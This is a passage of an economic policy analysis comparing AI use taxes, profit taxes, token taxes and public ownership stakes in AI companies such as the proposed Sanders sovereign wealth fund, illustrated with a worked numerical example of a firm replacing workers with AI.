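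## Taxes on AI, taxes on profits and shared ownership

A government can also leave pay to firms and redistribute the gains from AI afterward. It can tax the use of AI, tax the profits of the companies that own it, or take a stake in those companies and share out the income. A tax on use changes how many people a firm replaces with AI, while a tax on pure profit only changes who gets the money.

### Who gains and loses from each tax

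In the worked example, a tax of 5 on each AI-made unit raises the firm's cost of AI from 50 to 55. The table compares this tax with a 10 percent tax on profit.

| | No tax | Tax of 5 per AI-made unit | 10% tax on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 15 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Wage | 35 | 37.5 | 35 |
| Units made by AI | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Price | 75 | 77.5 | 75 |
| Workers' rents | 112.5 | 153 | 112.5 |
| Customers' gains | 312.5 | 253 | 312.5 |
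| Profit after tax | 850 | 812.5 | 765 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 25 | 85 |
| Total gains | 1,275 | 1,244 | 1,275 |

The AI tax helps workers partly at customers' expense. The workers the firm rehires would work for between 35 and 37.5 each and replace AI that costs 50, which saves 34 in total. But customers go without 2.5 units that cost 50 each to make and that they valued at more than 75 each, which loses 66 in total. A tax does more damage when the price is already too high, as Lehr and Restrepo warned about AI that sells above cost.

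A tax of 5 also raises the most revenue. A tax of 10 would restore the wage of 40 and the 20 jobs that existed before AI, but it would raise nothing, because the firm would stop using AI. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel describe this conflict as built into most of the proposals, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves too little to tax to raise serious money.

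The tax on profit does not change hiring or prices, and neither does a profit tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A rate of about 5 percent would raise enough to pay workers the 41 they gain from the AI tax, without increasing the price.

A tax on AI use makes more sense when replacing people does harm that the firm ignores. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, that harm is the customer spending other firms lose, and in Balmaceda's model it is the output lost when a machine replaces a more productive person. A profit tax does not correct either harm.

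Governments could also stop taxing labor more heavily than machines. According to PYMNTS, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford points out that American companies pay less tax when they replace workers, partly because they no longer owe payroll taxes. He suggests that fixing this could work better than a new tax on computing. If the firm in the example had to pay a 10 percent payroll tax, it would employ 12.7 people at a wage of 32.7. Abolishing the tax would raise the wage to 35 and employment to 15 without raising the price, which depends only on the cost of AI. The government would lose 42 in revenue, which a 5 percent tax on profit could replace.

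### Where a profit tax falls short

Some profit only repays earlier spending. AI raises the firm's profit from 800 to 850, so the system was worth building if developing it cost the equivalent of 40 a year. But a 30 percent tax that ignored the development cost would leave only 35 of the additional 50, and a firm that expected such a tax would not have built the system. If the firm could deduct the 40, it would pay tax on the remaining 10 and keep 7, so it would still build the system.

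American law lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment at once. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has circulated a draft that would end this immediate deduction for data centers. The change would make the tax fall more heavily on investment, which is a drawback if the aim is to share profits but an advantage if the aim is to slow construction.

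A tax on AI profits alone would also miss most of the firm's profit. Of the 850 total, 800 predates AI and comes from the firm's power over prices and wages. AI developers may have little taxable profit for years, since OpenAI, for example, spent more than twice its revenue in 2025. Gordon and Patel say that a tax on true windfalls would not discourage AI use but would be hard to collect. They would rather tax all income from capital more effectively. They cite budget projections in which AI reduces federal debt most when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to people with the highest incomes, even though only part of those gains is taxed. If the gains were taxed at ordinary rates, debt as a share of the economy would fall below its current level.

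The firm could also move profit abroad. If it put its AI in a foreign subsidiary and paid the subsidiary 90 for each of the 10 units, 400 of the 850 in profit would be recorded in the other country. The AI-made units would still be sold at home, so a tax on use could apply to them there.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill AI use. The government collects such a tax at the point of sale, so it taxes AI where people use it instead of where the models run. This matters most to countries that use AI but have no AI company to tax.

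An importing country can even gain from taxing AI, as the earlier example of a developer selling to competing firms shows. Suppose the developer is foreign, charges 55 per unit and earns a profit of 50, which the importing country cannot tax. If that country taxes AI at 5 per unit, the price including tax rises to 57.5, because the developer absorbs half the tax to limit its loss of sales. Workers gain 91, the government collects 25 and customers lose 109, so the country is about 6 better off. The developer loses 37.5. Workers would not gain from the higher price if firms would not rehire anyone, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

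### Proposals to tax AI use

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced in August. The House referred it to two committees. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay the higher of 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, and that the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The token tax would matter mainly for companies that give AI away or bundle it cheaply with other products.

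A 3 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would raise about $500 million. Such a tax would barely affect the replacement of workers by AI. In the worked example, it would add 1.5 to the AI's cost of 50 and raise the wage from 35 to 35.75.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the sponsor's office, says that a company running an open-weight model would owe the bill's tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer therefore couldn't avoid the tax just by switching from a developer's AI to a free model. To apply the tax, however, officials would have to determine why the insurer employs fewer people.

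The investor Mark Cuban proposes charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. He would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices. Unlike a percentage of revenue, a fixed charge adds proportionally more to the price as AI gets cheaper. Fifty cents adds 5 percent when a million tokens cost $10, and 50 percent when they cost $1. The charge would also give companies a reason to use the exempt models.

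Other proposals would tax electricity as a measure of AI use. Leddy reports that a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers, proposed by Representative Andrea Salinas, would raise a projected $1.76 billion a year. Some of those who would pay AI taxes have endorsed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a tax of 3 percent of revenue from model use, and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his company would accept a 10 percent tax on its token use.

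Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes governments outside the United States that want to tax AI but struggle to define what they would tax. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how officials would identify a single token. Casar replies that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and proposes measuring computing power as well so that companies can't manipulate the token count.

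*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favors rapid innovation, objects that automation lowers prices and so creates demand that will require more workers. That can be true when the new demand is for things that people make. In the worked example, output also grows, but AI produces all of the increase and five jobs disappear.

South Korea's cut to its tax credit for automation, described earlier, did take effect. It reduced an existing tax break instead of adding a new tax.

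### Public stakes, dividends and cash

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held 50 percent, so an investor who owned 10 percent of a company would end up with 5 percent. Companies that also have other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

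Senator Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Columbia Gorge News calculates $1,045. This would distribute 5 percent of the fund's value, or $350 billion, each year. But the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so it would depend on dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. Few large technology companies distribute close to 5 percent of their value each year, and Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was under $2 billion. Unless the companies paid far more than is usual, Congress would have to find much of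 the money elsewhere.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the fund would also receive shares whenever a company issues more, including when it pays employees in shares. For every new share an investor buys, the fund would get one for free. The tax would therefore fall on future investment as well as past gains, and AI companies still raise a great deal of money from investors.

Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that a government that owns AI companies can't regulate them neutrally, since it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already controlled, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The bill's answer to the second point is that AI is a public resource because developers built it from the writing, art and code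 of millions of people.

The fund could also reduce employment and pay, because it would be the largest owner of every major AI company. In the model of Azar and Vives, shared ownership of rivals always reduces both. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate competitors and requires it to promote fair competition, which reduces the risk if the managers obey.

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller transfer, in which it would give the U.S. government a 5 percent stake, and it wants other AI developers to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) calls the conversations very preliminary. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Paying out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would give every American about $6 a year.

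The idea fits a set of proposals in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). OpenAI describes the proposals as early and exploratory. They include a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder notes that the paper does not say who would finance the fund.

Dividends from a fund can vary a lot. Alaska's oil-funded dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A regular cash payment financed by taxes could be steadier. Amodei has written that taxes on relevant companies could finance a universal basic income, and Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone checks large enough to provide a "universal HIGH INCOME". Neither statement, as reported, includes an amount or a tax rate.

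### How much of the firm workers would need to own

A worker who also owns part of the firm gets back some of the lost wage as profit. In the worked example, each of the 15 remaining workers loses 5 because of AI, or 75 in all. The five who lose their jobs are only 12.5 worse off in total, because their alternatives are worth almost as much to them as the old wage of 40. To recover the combined loss of 87.5, workers would need a new stake of 10.3 percent in the firm's profit of 850. If all 20 held equal shares, the stake would have to be 11.8 percent to fully compensate those who lost 5 each.

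Replacing all the wages that the firm stops paying takes a larger stake, as the following comparison with the firm before AI shows.

| Cost of AI | Profit | Loss of workers' rents | Stake that covers it | Fall in total wages | Stake that replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 850 | 87.5 | 10% | 275 | 32% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 500 | 50% |
| 30 | 1,250 | 187.5 | 15% | 675 | 54% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 200 | 12.5% | 800 | 50% |

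(The wage figures ignore whatever dismissed workers earn elsewhere.)

Workers receive these stakes when AI arrives. Shares they already owned would help much less, because AI that costs 50 raises profit by only 50. Even workers who already owned the entire firm would lose 87.5 in rents and gain 50 in profit. Customers get most of the benefit, through the lower price.

Workers in that position would not want the firm to maximize profit. Suppose everyone who might work there owned the firm and ran it to maximize their combined profit and rents. They would stop holding down the wage, because the savings would come out of their own pay. They would employ 26.7 people at a wage of 46.7 and leave the AI unused, for a combined income of 1,067, compared with 962.5 under profit maximization. The price would still be high, at 73.3, because they would gain as much as any other owners from overcharging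 customers. Workers therefore need control of the firm as well as a claim on its profit to change what happens to pay.

### Who owns and controls AI companies

At Anthropic, ownership and control are almost completely separate. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the seven founders hold, through a company, a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no right to profit. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. Employees have a separate class of shares that votes only on certain matters and also carries no right to profit, though they may own ordinary shares too.

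Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that the company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the total, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These figures imply that the founders together own roughly 10 percent of the shares. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the shares and still 50.1 percent of the votes.

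The founders' gifts would therefore amount to about 8 percent of the company. The money could be significant if it went to people who lose their jobs to AI, but the pledges as reported don't commit it to them. Giving Anthropic's employees more shares would not reach those people either, since the call handlers its AI replaces work for its customers.

The proposed public stakes differ in how much control they would bring. If OpenAI's plan spread to Anthropic and gave the government 5 percent in ordinary shares, the government would get dividends but almost no influence. The Sanders bill would require companies to issue the fund new shares of every class in proportion, whatever their charters say. That appears to include Anthropic's special shares, which would give the fund a say in choosing the board's majority and half the votes, enough to block a decision but not to force one through.

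OpenAI's ownership was more concentrated after its 2025 restructuring. Its nonprofit foundation, which oversees the company, held 26 percent and Microsoft held 27 percent, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. The foundation could in principle spend its wealth on displaced workers, but they would have no legal claim to it.

Ownership would matter even if AI raised pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labor's falling share of income contributed about 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output per worker by more than it reduced workers' share. The estimate is fragile, because their formula for the effect on wages gives the opposite sign if capital is measured in thousands of dollars per hour of work instead of dollars. They also assume competition, and expect wages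 to fall if labor's share drops because of market power. They warn that, whether wages rise or fall, a falling labor share can endanger democracy if workers own little of the capital, and they cite Norway's oil fund as an example of how a country can avoid this.

### Income without bargaining power

Payments replace lost income, but they don't increase employers' need for workers. People who live on a dividend also depend on whoever decides its size, and they can't threaten to withhold anything.

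A universal payment helps people refuse bad jobs if savings let them search longer or survive a strike. But in the simplest model it has no effect on the wage a job must offer, because people receive it whether or not they work.

Unemployment benefits do raise the wage, because workers give them up when they take a job. If everyone without a job received 10, the firm in the worked example would have to pay each worker 10 more to attract the same number of people. It would raise the wage from 35 to 40, employ 10 people instead of 15, and use AI for the rest of the work.

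Some supporters of AI taxes would spend the money on jobs. Casar's bill would create a Work Protection Administration to fund work such as building housing and caring for children and older people. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants a jobs guarantee, along with free education and stronger unemployment insurance, according to Common Dreams. If a public job paid 40 and people liked it as much as working at the firm, the firm would have to pay 40 too. The firm would then keep 20 people, twice as many as with the unemployment benefit, because those with the fewest alternatives could not demand more than 40.

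Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution", which means giving people ownership stakes rather than cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. A stake is harder to take away than a payment that Congress must renew. But it gives people bargaining power only if it comes with votes, and a public fund's managers would hold its votes. Under the Sanders bill, the managers would be seven commissioners appointed by the president, one of them representing labor.

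A public job protects pay even when AI costs less than the wage, but the government then has to employ everyone. If AI cost 30, the firm would hire nobody at a wage of 40 and would earn a profit of 1,225. Paying the 20 former workers 40 each would cost the government 800, about 65 percent of that profit. The value of their new work would reduce the net cost.
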